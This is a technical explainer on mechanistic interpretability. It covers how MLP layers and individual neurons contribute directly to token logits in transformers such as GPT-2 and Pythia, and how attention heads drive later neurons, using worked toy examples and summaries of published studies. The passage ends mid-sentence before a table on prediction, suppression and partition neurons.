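# Feed-forward outputs as direct logit contributions, and the measurement of how attention heads drive downstream neurons

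## How attention heads, neurons and logits are connected

A transformer language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary. Most of the computation between input and prediction happens in two kinds of component, attention heads and feed-forward layers. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. Feed-forward layers, usually called MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, transform the information at each position separately, and each layer contains thousands of simple units called neurons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how these components produce a given prediction by studying a trained model's weights and internal values.

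Researchers can measure how much an MLP layer, or a single neuron in it, adds directly to the model's score for a candidate next token. They can also measure how strongly an earlier attention head drives a later neuron. Both measurements are possible because each component of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, which later components take as input. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this additive structure in detail, and most later work has kept its vocabulary.

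### From token to prediction

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a language model splits the text into tokens and keeps one vector for each position. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, each vector is 768 numbers long. The model predicts what comes after "in" from the vector at the last position.

The running vector begins as an embedding, a learned vector that the model looks up for the token "in". GPT-2 adds a second learned vector that depends only on the position. In each of the model's twelve layers, the attention heads add their output vectors to the running vector, and then the MLP layer computes and adds its own. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream and say that components "read" from it and "write" to it. Reading means multiplying the stream by a learned matrix or taking its dot product with a learned vector, and writing means adding a vector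 to it.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that holds one direction for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of the normalised stream with that token's direction, plus a constant in some models. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, which is why many studies report the difference between two tokens' logits rather than a single logit.

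### Normalisation

Heads and MLP layers also take a normalised copy of the stream as their input, while the stream itself stays unchanged. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* breaks into four steps: subtract the mean of the vector's entries, divide by their standard deviation, multiply each entry by a learned weight, and add a learned bias.

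Suppose the stream had only four entries, (3, −1, 3, −1). The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, so the first two steps give (1, −1, 1, −1). Many newer models, including Llama 2, use RMSNorm, which skips the centring and divides by the root mean square of the entries. For this vector the root mean square is √5, or about 2.24, so the result is roughly (1.34, −0.45, 1.34, −0.45).

Of LayerNorm's four steps, only the division is non-linear, because the divisor depends on the whole stream. To split a result into contributions, researchers usually use frozen normalisation, in which they record the divisor from the actual forward pass (here, 2) and treat it as a constant. LayerNorm then becomes a linear map plus a constant. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that its learned weights can be folded into the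 next matrix. With the divisor frozen, the contributions add up exactly for the pass that took place, but they only approximate the effect of removing a component, since that would also change the divisor.

### The stream as a sum

Because every write is an addition, the stream at any position and depth is a plain sum:

stream = token embedding + position embedding + outputs of all earlier heads + outputs of all earlier MLP layers

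Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, concludes that, apart from biases, the input to any component is exactly the sum of contributions from identifiable earlier components. A logit at the end of the model can likewise be split into one term per component.

In GPT-2 small, the final residual stream is the sum of two embedding terms, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs, and the MLP outputs split further into contributions from 36,864 neurons. All of these share 768 dimensions. With 48 neurons per dimension, the neurons' output directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so a component that reads along one direction will pick up a little of the output of many others.

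The 768 individual entries of the residual stream have no meaning of their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that, leaving normalisation aside, one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it accordingly, and get a model with the same behaviour. The important quantity is the angle between two directions, such as the direction a head writes and the direction a neuron reads, or the direction a neuron writes and a token's direction in the unembedding.

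### Attention heads

An attention head does two separable things. It determines how much to take from each position, and it determines what to take. For the first, the head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at the current position and every earlier one. The dot products of the query with the keys, after scaling and a softmax, give attention weights that are positive and sum to 1. For the second, the head multiplies the normalised stream at each of those positions by a fixed matrix and averages the results, using the attention weights. Leaving biases out, the output at position *i* is

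head output(*i*) = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ **M** **x**ⱼ

where **x**ⱼ is the normalised stream at position *j*, *a*ᵢⱼ is the attention weight, and **M** is the product of two smaller learned matrices, the value and output matrices. Those are narrow. In GPT-2 small they pass through 64 dimensions, so a head can only ever write into a 64-dimensional slice of the 768.

In Nanda's Eiffel Tower example, a head at "in" could put nearly all its attention on "Tower", where earlier layers have already looked up the location, and copy the information that raises the logit of "Paris". The head transports a fact that is stored elsewhere in the model. Once the attention weights are fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the residual streams it reads, which makes heads fairly easy to trace.

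### Neurons

An MLP layer acts on each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. Each neuron has a vector of input weights **r**, a bias *b* and a vector of output weights **w**, and both vectors are as long as the stream is wide. The neuron first computes a single number, its pre-activation:

*z* = **r** · **x** + *b*

It then applies a non-linear function *g* to get its activation, and writes the activation times **w**. The layer's output is the sum over its neurons:

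MLP(**x**) = Σᵤ *g*(**r**ᵤ · **x** + *b*ᵤ) **w**ᵤ + constant

In older networks, *g* was often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth variant that multiplies *z* by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. GELU leaves large positive values almost unchanged, turns large negative values into nearly zero, and turns mildly negative values into small negative numbers. For example, a pre-activation of −1 gives about −0.16 under GELU, compared with 0 under ReLU.

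In the four-number example, let the normalised stream be (1, −1, 1, −1), the input weights (0.5, −1, 1, 0.5) and the bias −0.5. The dot product is 2, so the pre-activation is 1.5 and the GELU activation is about 1.40. With output weights (0, 2, −1, 0), the neuron adds (0, 2.80, −1.40, 0) to the stream. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same output weights, but its activation varies with the prompt. It may be close to zero, or slightly negative, which reverses the signs of what the neuron adds.

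Many recent models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two vectors of input weights and so takes two readings of the residual stream. The neuron applies the non-linear function to one reading and multiplies the result by the other.

The non-linear function also makes the neuron a sensible unit of study. Ferrando and colleagues note that without it, one could rotate the hidden layer and undo the rotation in the output weights, so no hidden unit would be special. The non-linearity encourages the network to align meaningful properties with individual neurons but does not guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues had limited success in finding neurons they could interpret, and in a later comment on their paper, co-author Chris Olah cited evidence that typical neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things.

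A neuron takes input from only one position, so any information it responds to from earlier in the text must have arrived through an attention head. If a neuron fires at "in" because of an earlier mention of the Eiffel Tower, its input combines the embedding of "in", what heads moved to that position, and what earlier MLP layers computed from the two. This is why it is useful to ask which head drove a neuron. However, a head may get credit for information that an MLP layer computed at an earlier position and the head only moved.

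### Sequential and parallel layers

Whether a head can drive a neuron in its own layer depends on the model's design. In GPT-2 the two halves of a layer run in sequence. The model adds the heads' outputs to the stream, and the MLP layer reads the updated stream:

middle = stream + attention(stream)
new stream = middle + MLP(middle)

Other models run them in parallel, so that both halves read the stream as it stood at the start of the layer:

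new stream = stream + attention(stream) + MLP(stream)

The Pythia models, a suite from the research group EleutherAI, use the parallel design at every size. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) chose it for *Pythia* because it makes training more efficient and was becoming common in the largest models. Earlier reports had found that it hurt models below 6 billion parameters, but Biderman and colleagues saw no such loss against comparable models.

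This difference changes which heads can affect a given neuron. With layers numbered from 1, a neuron in layer 5 of GPT-2 small has 60 heads upstream, while one in layer 5 of Pythia-160M, which has the same number of heads per layer, has 48. Neurons in the first layer of a Pythia model have no heads upstream. Pythia also handles position inside the attention computation instead of adding a position vector to the stream, so the input to a first-layer neuron depends only on the current token. The heads in Pythia's last layer have no neurons downstream. Applying the GPT-2 layout to Pythia would therefore mean scoring connections between heads and neurons in the same layer, which do not exist.

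### Three small models

Much of the evidence on both measurements comes from three models. All of them use LayerNorm and GELU.

| | GELU-4L | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Width of the stream | 512 | 768 | 768 |
| Heads per layer | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Neurons per layer | 2,048 | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| Attention and MLP | sequential | sequential | parallel |
| Embedding and unembedding | separate | one shared matrix | separate |

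GELU-4L is one of twelve tiny models that Nanda trained for interpretability work, expecting them to be far easier to analyze than larger models and to share some mechanisms with them. It was trained on 22 billion tokens, 80% from the web and 20% Python code. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, used GELU-4L to look for cases where one component removes what another has written.

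GPT-2 small has become something like a standard test model. Researchers have already traced several of its circuits (groups of components that together carry out a task), so they can check a new method against a known answer. The interpretability company Goodfire did this in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. It chose a task in which the model must produce a number greater than an earlier one, because the known circuit for that task relies heavily on MLP layers. Wang's 2026 study still includes both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, partly for the same reason. Small models are also faster to analyze. Scoring every possible connection from the weights took 15 seconds on GPT-2 small and 11 minutes on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters.

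Pythia-160M has about 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, much like GPT-2 small. It is useful because Biderman and colleagues published 154 training snapshots of each Pythia model and trained all sizes on the same data in the same order, so researchers can see when a mechanism appears and whether it persists at larger scale. They kept the embedding and unembedding separate because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretation easier.

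What holds in these models may not hold in large ones. Within the Pythia suite, for example, accuracy on a task came to track how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data in models of 2.8 billion parameters and up, but this relationship was largely absent in the smaller models.

### Two questions about a neuron

For a neuron that fires on some prompt, the first measurement shows how much its output (or that of its whole MLP layer) adds to a token's logit. The second shows which attention heads made the neuron fire.

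If a neuron is in the last MLP layer and normalisation is frozen, its direct contribution to the logits is its whole effect on them, since nothing comes between the neuron and the unembedding. A neuron in an earlier layer can also affect the logits indirectly, through later heads and neurons that take its output as input. A neuron's pre-activation is the dot product of its input weights with the sum of earlier components' outputs, so it splits into one term per component. The neuron's activation doesn't split this way because the activation function is non-linear. Researchers can study how a head drives a neuron from the weights alone, by scoring how well the head's output directions match the neuron's input weights, or from the head's actual output on a prompt.

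Researchers also study components by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zero, an average, or its value on another prompt. A component's direct effect on a logit is what its output contributes through the unembedding, without any response from later components. Its total effect is the change in the logit when one ablates the component and recomputes everything downstream. The two can differ substantially. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. Ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, because changes in later components add back 0.3.

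## The direct logit contribution of a feed-forward layer

A model computes its logits from the sum of its components' outputs, so a component's contribution to a token's logit is approximately the dot product of its output and the token's unembedding vector. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution (DLA) and the result a direct logit contribution. The final normalisation complicates the calculation because it acts on the whole sum before the unembedding.

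### Deriving the formula

Let **x** be the final residual stream at the position where the model is predicting, and **t** the token's direction in the unembedding. In a model with LayerNorm, and leaving aside any constant in the unembedding,

logit = **t** · (**γ** ⊙ (**x** − mean of **x**) / σ + **β**)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the entries of **x**, **γ** and **β** are LayerNorm's learned gain and bias, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication.

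With σ frozen, the gain and the divisor are both constants, and one can move them onto the token's direction:

**d** = (**γ** ⊙ **t**) / σ

The logit becomes **d** · (**x** − mean of **x**) plus a constant. Since **x** is a sum, a component that added **c** to it contributes **d** · (**c** − mean of **c**). Subtracting the mean from the entries of **d** instead gives the same number, so from here on **d** is the centred direction and the contribution is **d** · **c**. Centring is unnecessary with RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean.

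Because each neuron adds its activation *a*ᵤ times its output weights **w**ᵤ, an MLP layer's contribution splits again:

layer's contribution = Σᵤ *a*ᵤ (**w**ᵤ · **d**) + constant

Apart from σ, the factor in brackets depends only on the weights. It determines which tokens a neuron promotes when it fires, while the activation determines how strongly it does so on a given prompt. The same split applies to gated MLPs, because a gated neuron still multiplies a fixed output vector by one number.

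*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) applies this kind of formula to GPT-2 and Pythia. It restricts the formula to models that normalise each component's input but not the stream itself. The original BERT normalises the stream after every addition, so a component's output would pass through several normalisations before reaching the end, and the derivation above would not hold.

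An MLP layer writes at every position, but **x** is the stream at one position only. What the layer wrote at "Tower" can reach the stream at "in" only if a later attention head copies it there, and DLA then counts it as part of that head's contribution. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) makes this explicit by writing the next-token logit as a sum of attention and MLP outputs at the final prompt position, then splitting each head's term, but not the MLP terms, by source position.

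### A worked example

In a small example model, the stream has three entries. At the predicting position, the MLP layer's input is (0, 1, 2), the sum of a token embedding **e** = (0, 0, 1) and the outputs of two attention heads, **h1** = (0, 1, 2) and **h2** = (0, 0, −1). Two tokens have the directions A = (1, 0, 0) and B = (0, 1, 0). To keep the arithmetic short, the activation function is ReLU and normalisation only divides by a frozen constant, which is 1 before the MLP layer and 2 at the end.

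Neuron 1 has input weights (0, 0, 1), a bias of −1 and output weights (6, 2, 0). Its pre-activation is 2 − 1 = 1, so its activation is 1. Neuron 2 has input weights (0, 1, 0), no bias and output weights (0, 2, 0), and its activation is also 1. Together they write (6, 4, 0), which brings the final stream to (6, 5, 2). Halving each output and taking dot products with the token directions gives every component's contribution:

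| Component | Logit of A | Logit of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **h1** | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **h2** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 1 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 3 | 2.5 | +0.5 |

The whole MLP layer contributes +1 to the logit difference A minus B, a modest net push towards A. This is the sum of two opposing contributions, one of which is twice as large as the total.

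Similar cancellation occurs in real models. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) examines a prompt ending "The appropriate next action is to", where ordinary DLA assigns the final layer +0.7 logits. The paper splits the readout direction into learned features, which are directions that tend to have a recognisable meaning. Features for verification and checking account for +3.5 logits at that layer, but features for "assume" and related verbs, together with various others, offset most of this. Although the split is by feature rather than by neuron, it also shows that a layer's total can be small when its individual contributions are large.

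### Choosing a baseline

The table also shows why looking at a single token's logit can be misleading. Neuron 2 contributes nothing to A's logit, but it makes A less likely by raising B's logit. Neuron 1 raises both logits, and only the difference of 2 between its contributions affects the choice between A and B.

Chen and colleagues deal with this by subtracting the vocabulary mean, the average of all tokens' unembedding vectors, from the target token's vector before computing **d**. (This is a different mean from LayerNorm's, which averages the entries of one vector.) A contribution then measures how much a component raises a token's logit relative to the average token's logit. If A and B were the whole vocabulary, neuron 1 would contribute +1 to A and neuron 2 would contribute −0.5, half the figures for A minus B.

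For tasks with a natural wrong answer, they use the difference between the two tokens' vectors instead. The vocabulary mean cancels in this difference, so they don't need to subtract it. However, the difference measures only how much a component favours one token over the other. A component that detects that the next word must be a name, and raises two candidate names equally, scores zero on this measure, though it would score well against the vocabulary mean.

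### Biases

Papers treat biases differently. A neuron's input bias acts through its activation, so it is not a separate term. Without its bias of −1, neuron 1 in the example would have an activation of 2 and contribute twice as much. The MLP layer adds the same output bias vector on every prompt. This vector can be counted towards the layer's contribution, but not towards any neuron's. LayerNorm's **β** adds a constant to each token's logit and is not part of any component's contribution.

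Chen and colleagues drop the attention and MLP biases from their decomposition because they carry no information about the input. This is harmless when comparing components, but the remaining terms no longer add up to the logit. Elhage and colleagues note that biases can instead be folded into the weights by giving the residual stream an extra dimension that always equals one.

### The cost of freezing the normalisation

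*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports the error that frozen normalisation introduces for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the researchers subtracted each head's output from the final stream, recomputed LayerNorm, and measured the change in the correct token's logit. DLA values differed from these changes by 49% of their average size (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). In a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the error was zero, as it must be algebraically.

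That is a large error for a measure that people often quote to two decimal places. It was measured for heads and single-token logits, so the error for MLP layers could be higher or lower. It should also be smaller for the difference between two logits that are close together, because a change in the divisor rescales both.

The error arises because normalisation, apart from its bias, discards the stream's length and keeps its direction. A component that only lengthens the stream therefore leaves the logits unchanged, but the frozen formula still assigns it a contribution. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) found that this error was substantial in VideoMamba, a video classifier that uses a recurrent state-space design instead of attention. Projecting onto the classifier's direction reproduced the logit's value exactly, but 32–44% of that direction lay along the stream and had no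 influence on the logit.

They replaced it with a direction averaged over the path the stream takes as each block adds its output. The blocks' contributions still sum exactly, but each now depends on what the stream contained before that block.

Some neurons act mainly by changing the divisor, so their direct contributions are almost zero when measured with frozen normalisation. However, all the direct contributions to one prediction share the same final divisor, so they can be compared. Elhage and colleagues warn that routes through different sets of layers can't be compared in this way, because each normalisation along a route has its own divisor.

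### Are neuron contributions strictly additive?

*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for changing facts stored in a model and supports it with a theorem that any MLP neuron's contribution to a logit is "strictly additive and independent of other neurons in the logit space".

Yang and colleagues prove this by writing the final stream as the sum of the embedding, all attention outputs and all neuron outputs, then taking its dot product with the token's vector. The embedding and attention outputs form a base logit, and each neuron adds its activation times the dot product of its output weights with the token's vector. Yang and colleagues then state that for any set of active neurons, the logit equals the base plus the sum of those neurons' terms, with no interactions.

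The proof omits the final normalisation and the biases. Freezing the normalisation's divisor and listing the biases separately would fix this. The proof also takes every activation and attention output as given, which limits what the theorem can establish. With those values fixed from one forward pass, additivity is just the distributive law, and the theorem describes how to divide up a logit that the model has already computed.

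If we remove some neurons from the last MLP layer, we can predict the new logit by subtracting their contributions, provided the divisor stays frozen. This works because those neurons do not take one another's outputs as input and only the unembedding follows. In the toy model, switching off neuron 2 raises A minus B from 0.5 to 1.5, as its contribution of −1 predicts.

Subtracting a neuron's direct contribution does not give the effect of removing it when a later layer reads its output. Suppose a neuron in an earlier layer, rather than a head, had written **h1**. Its direct contribution to A minus B is −0.5, so by the theorem removing it should raise the difference from 0.5 to 1. But without **h1** the MLP layer's input is (0, 0, 0). The pre-activations of neurons 1 and 2 fall to −1 and 0, so both neurons output 0 and A minus B drops to 0. A's logit therefore exceeds B's only when the earlier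 neuron is present, even though that neuron's direct contribution is negative.

So the additivity claim correctly describes a completed forward pass, but it doesn't establish what happens when someone intervenes on the model, as in knowledge editing.

### The log-probability-increase score

There is a further mismatch in *ACE*. The theorem concerns logits, but Yang and colleagues rank neurons by a different quantity, the increase in the log-probability of the answer when one adds the neuron's output to the stream. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, use the same type of score to study how Llama 2 7B answers questions such as who Mozart's mother was:

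score = log *p*(answer | stream + neuron's output) − log *p*(answer | stream)

Both probabilities come from applying the unembedding and softmax directly to the residual stream at the neuron's layer, before later layers add to it.

Because softmax is non-linear, the score depends on what is already in the stream. In the toy model, with A and B as the whole vocabulary and the divisor still 2, adding neuron 1's output to (0, 1, 2) raises A's probability from 38% to 82%, for a score of 0.77. If neuron 2's output is already in the stream, adding neuron 1's output raises A's probability from 18% to 62%, for a score of 1.23. Neuron 1's direct contribution to A minus B is +2 in both cases.

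The scores also aren't additive. Neuron 2 alone has a score of −0.73, so the two neurons' separate scores sum to about 0.05, but adding both outputs raises the log-probability by 0.50.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that additivity holds only approximately here, and derive the approximation. For a small change, a token's log-probability rises by roughly its own logit contribution minus the average contribution across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability. For neuron 1 this gives about 1.24, compared with a true value of 0.77, so the approximation is poor for a neuron this strong. The derivation also helps in judging the vocabulary-mean convention, which subtracts an unweighted average. That average gives tens of thousands of implausible tokens the same weight as the few plausible ones, although the probability of the answer depends mostly on the plausible ones.

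Unlike DLA, the log-probability score gives little weight to further increases in a token's logit once its probability is close to 1. However, a neuron's rank under this score depends partly on how early or late its layer is.

A high score also doesn't show how much the model depends on a neuron. Yang and colleagues removed 27 neurons from Qwen3-8B whose output weights pointed towards vocabulary that included the correct answer, and accuracy fell to 3.2%. When they removed 27 other high-scoring neurons without this link to the answer, accuracy was 59.4%.

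### Fifty models of elliptic curves

In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) used DLA to guide a whole analysis of transformers trained on a number theory task. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and its rank is, roughly, the number of independent solutions in fractions that generate infinitely many others. Konda trained small transformers to tell curves of rank 0 from curves of rank 1, given 128 Frobenius traces per curve. These traces are numbers derived from counting the equation's solutions in modular arithmetic.

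Each model had two layers, with 4 heads and 512 ReLU neurons per layer, and about half a million parameters. Konda trained 50 of them from different random starts using 62,298 curves, with 20% held out for testing. On average, they classified 98.7% of rank-0 curves and 99.5% of rank-1 curves correctly. The models output two class scores instead of next-token predictions, so the natural quantity to split into contributions is the difference between those scores. A final linear layer computes the scores from an extra position called CLS.

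Konda summed the outputs of every head and MLP layer at the CLS position and projected them onto that difference. The layer-1 MLP (the layers are numbered 0 and 1) had a mean absolute contribution 3.2 times that of the layer-0 MLP and 7.5 times that of an individual head. The heads together accounted for less than 15% of the variance in the score difference. Konda therefore examined the neurons of the layer-1 MLP.

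The neuron-level results show that weights alone can be a misleading measure of a neuron's importance. Konda ranked the 512 neurons by how strongly their output weights pointed along the class difference, then tested how well the summed contributions of the top few separated the two ranks. The top five neurons gave an AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen rank-0 curve scores higher than a randomly chosen rank-1 curve) between 0.501 and 0.507, no better than guessing. The ten neurons with the largest weights could move the score a long way, but none were among the 100 whose activations best distinguished the classes.

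Ranking neurons by their activations worked much better. A simple classifier using the 20 most discriminating neurons reached an AUROC of 0.992. With the model's own weights, these neurons' total contribution towards rank 0 averaged 9.71 on rank-0 curves and 1.19 on rank-1 curves. The model therefore indicates rank 1 mostly by the absence of a large contribution towards rank 0, and something outside these neurons, such as a bias, must shift the output towards rank 1.

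DLA is poorly suited to this case because it compares each output with zero. On a rank-1 curve, it shows these neurons making a small contribution in the wrong direction, although the fact that they barely activate is what identifies the curve. Seeing this requires comparing contributions across inputs.

### Why the measure may understate early layers

Konda's factor of 3.2 compares the full effect of one MLP with part of the effect of another. The layer-1 MLP is the last component in the model, so its direct contribution is its entire effect, apart from normalisation. The layer-0 MLP can also act through the heads and neurons of layer 1, and DLA attributes those effects to layer 1. The sum covers only the CLS position, so it also omits what the layer-0 MLP wrote at the 128 number positions.

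Other evidence from the same models suggests that the uncounted routes carry much of the information. The CLS position starts from the same learned vector for every curve, so any information about a particular curve that the layer-1 neurons respond to there must have arrived through attention heads. Yet the heads' direct contributions explain less than 15% of the variance. Konda also swapped parts of the stream between rank-0 and rank-1 curves. In layer 0, swaps at individual number positions affected the outcome, but in layer 1 only swaps at CLS did. Each swap replaced the whole stream at a position, so the results don't isolate the MLP's contribution.

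*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which translates trained transformers into readable programs, argues that if an early MLP layer affects the model's output mainly through a later head, one should multiply the layer's output by that head's value and output matrices before applying the unembedding. Projecting the layer's output directly captures only a "side-effect" and can produce an illusory interpretation. Even the corrected projection leaves out components that matter because they influence where later heads attend.

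Yu and colleagues therefore use a separate measure for neurons in shallow layers. They find the 300 "attention neurons" (single dimensions inside the heads) with the highest log-probability scores. They then take the dot product of each earlier MLP neuron's output with the input weights of those 300, weighting each by its importance. An early neuron can score highly on this measure without promoting the answer token.

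Crediting indirect routes can create the opposite problem, giving a lot of credit to components that aren't specific to the task. Chen and colleagues trace credit backwards from the logit through all later components, and find that layer-0 components receive a lot of it in GPT-2 small. They used prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the model should answer with the name that occurs only once, and compared them with similar control prompts in which no name repeats. Components in layers 2 to 6 that earlier intervention experiments had tied to the task appeared among the traced contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts. The layer-0 components appeared almost as often on the control prompts as on the original ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that these components behave like a bias term, contributing to every prompt whether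 or not the task is present.

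## Reading a neuron's output weights as tokens

The dot product of a neuron's output weights with a token's direction is one factor in the neuron's direct logit contribution, and it is the same on every prompt. A researcher can compute it for every token in the vocabulary and sort the results to see which tokens' logits the neuron would raise or lower most if it fired. This is the neuron's fixed reading. Its realised reading is the direct logit contribution itself, which also depends on the activation and the final divisor.

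In the toy model above, neuron 1 has output weights (6, 2, 0), so its fixed reading is 6 for A and 2 for B on every prompt. With an activation of 1 and a divisor of 2, its realised reading was 3 and 1. On a prompt where its pre-activation is negative, the realised reading is zero but the fixed reading is still 6 and 2. A neuron can therefore have a striking list of tokens in its fixed reading but almost never contribute to their logits.

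### The key-value view

Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that feed-forward layers work as key-value memories. In a key-value store, a query that matches a key retrieves the value stored with it. Each neuron's input weights are its key, and its output weights are its value. The dot product of the residual stream with the key measures how well they match. The activation function turns this match into a coefficient, and the layer adds up the values, each multiplied by its coefficient.

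Describing an MLP in terms of keys and values only renames the parts of its formula, so the description predicts nothing without a claim about what the keys and values contain. Geva and colleagues made such a claim in 2022. They translated the values into tokens and argued that feed-forward layers build predictions by promoting concepts, meaning groups of related tokens. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) credit that work with the idea of neurons tied to particular tokens, which they call next-token neurons.

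The comparison with a memory is loose. Many neurons are active at once, so the layer returns a mixture of values rather than one stored item, and these values can cancel each other out. Unlike attention weights, the activations don't sum to 1, and some are negative.

### The " an" neuron

*We Found an Neuron in GPT-2* (Miller and Neo, 2023) describes a neuron tied closely to one token. Miller and Neo wanted to know how GPT-2 chooses between the tokens " a" and " an", which include the leading space, before it has produced the word that determines which is correct. They struggled to find a prompt on which GPT-2 small would choose " an", so they switched to GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. Their prompt describes someone picking a pear from a pear tree and ends "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave " an" a probability of 64%.

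To find the layer responsible, they used the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer, as though the model ended there. The change in a token's lens score from one layer to the next is only roughly the direct contribution of the components in between, because the normalisation's divisor changes too. The gap between the logits of " an" and " a" jumped after the MLP in layer 31, counting from 0.

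Miller and Neo then changed "apple" to "lemon", which made the model favour " a". They reran the lemon prompt, each time setting one component's output to its value on the apple prompt. Restoring the whole layer 31 MLP this way recovered 49% of the difference between the two prompts. Restoring only its neuron 892 recovered 50%, so the layer's other neurons together added nothing to the recovery.

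Layer 31 appeared responsible for nearly the whole shift under the logit lens, but for half of it under patching. Miller and Neo's untested guess is that a later MLP layer adds to the logit of " a" on the lemon prompt, and that restoring layer 31 does little to change that contribution.

These results come from a single pair of prompts. For a broader test, Miller and Neo ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often " an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The neuron's output weights also have a much larger dot product with " an" than any other neuron's. This neuron's input weights point partly along the same direction, so it may in part amplify a signal for " an" already in the residual stream.

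### The congruence score

Miller and Neo call the dot product of a neuron's output weights with a token's embedding their congruence. Neo and colleagues turn it into a score for each neuron by taking the largest value over the vocabulary:

score = max over tokens *t* of (**w** · **e**ₜ)

Here **w** is the neuron's output weights and **e**ₜ is the token's embedding. When they looked up the highest-scoring neuron for each token in GPT-2 Large, they found most of these neurons in the later layers, so they took the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers as their next-token neurons.

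A neuron with a high score for one token may also promote others. Miller and Neo searched for neurons that were much more congruent with a token than any other neuron was, and found neuron 1921 in layer 28 for " though". Its activation didn't reliably indicate when the model predicted " though", because the neuron also promotes " however". They then added the requirement that the token be much more congruent with the neuron than any other token was. The best pair was "i" and neuron 4142 in layer 33. In each of the top five pairs, the neuron's activation correlated strongly with predictions of its token. Because they selected these pairs for their unusually exclusive matches, the result provides little evidence about the typical neuron.

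The score also depends on the lengths of the vectors. Let tokens A and B have the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and compare two neurons:

| Neuron | Output weights | Length | Score | Cosine with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Q | (4, 4, 7) | 9 | 4 | 0.44 |

Neuron Q has the higher score only because its output vector is three times as long as P's. P's output vector points exactly in the direction of token A, while Q raises the logits of A and B equally and so never affects the choice between them.

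A component that all tokens share can inflate the score further. If both directions had a 1 as their third entry, Q's score would rise to 11 with no effect on the probabilities. Subtracting the vocabulary mean removes the shared component. If A and B were the whole vocabulary, this would lower Q's score to 0 and P's to 1.5.

A commenter on Miller and Neo's post asked why they hadn't used cosine similarity, which ignores length. They replied that the dot product gives the neuron's effect on the logits, and that if two neurons' output vectors point the same way, the longer one has more effect. But this is the effect per unit of activation, and the unit is partly arbitrary. In a ReLU network, halving a neuron's input weights and bias and doubling its output weights doubles its congruence with every token without changing the model's behaviour.

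With GELU the exchange is only approximate. If P has a pre-activation of 2, the rescaling reduces its contribution to A's logit, before normalisation, from 5.86 to 5.05. Training usually penalises large weights, which discourages a large imbalance between the lengths of the input and output weights but does not rule it out. Miller and Neo accepted that a score that included the input weights might be better. That score would still not account for how often the neuron fires.

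GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the dot product of a neuron's output weights with a token's embedding gives the neuron's direct effect on that token's logit. This does not hold in models such as Pythia, where the two matrices are separate. If a token's embedding is (1, 0, 0) and its unembedding direction is (0, 1, 0), neuron P scores 3 against the embedding and 0 against the unembedding. Its output resembles what the stream contains when that token is the current one, but has no direct effect on predicting it as the next token. Neo and colleagues write their formula with the embedding, but they also study two Pythia models, where a score for next-token neurons needs the unembedding.

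### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, look at the whole distribution of a neuron's logit effects instead of its largest value. They identify three patterns:

- A prediction neuron raises the logits of a coherent set of tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged. One example raises the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly used as years.
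- A suppression neuron does the opposite. One lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- A partition neuron splits the vocabulary in two. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

Three statistics detect these patterns automatically. Variance measures how widely the logit effects spread. Skew is positive when the extreme values are mostly high and negative when they are mostly low. Kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from a few extreme values, and equals 3 for a normal distribution. For a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, idealised versions of the three neurons would give:

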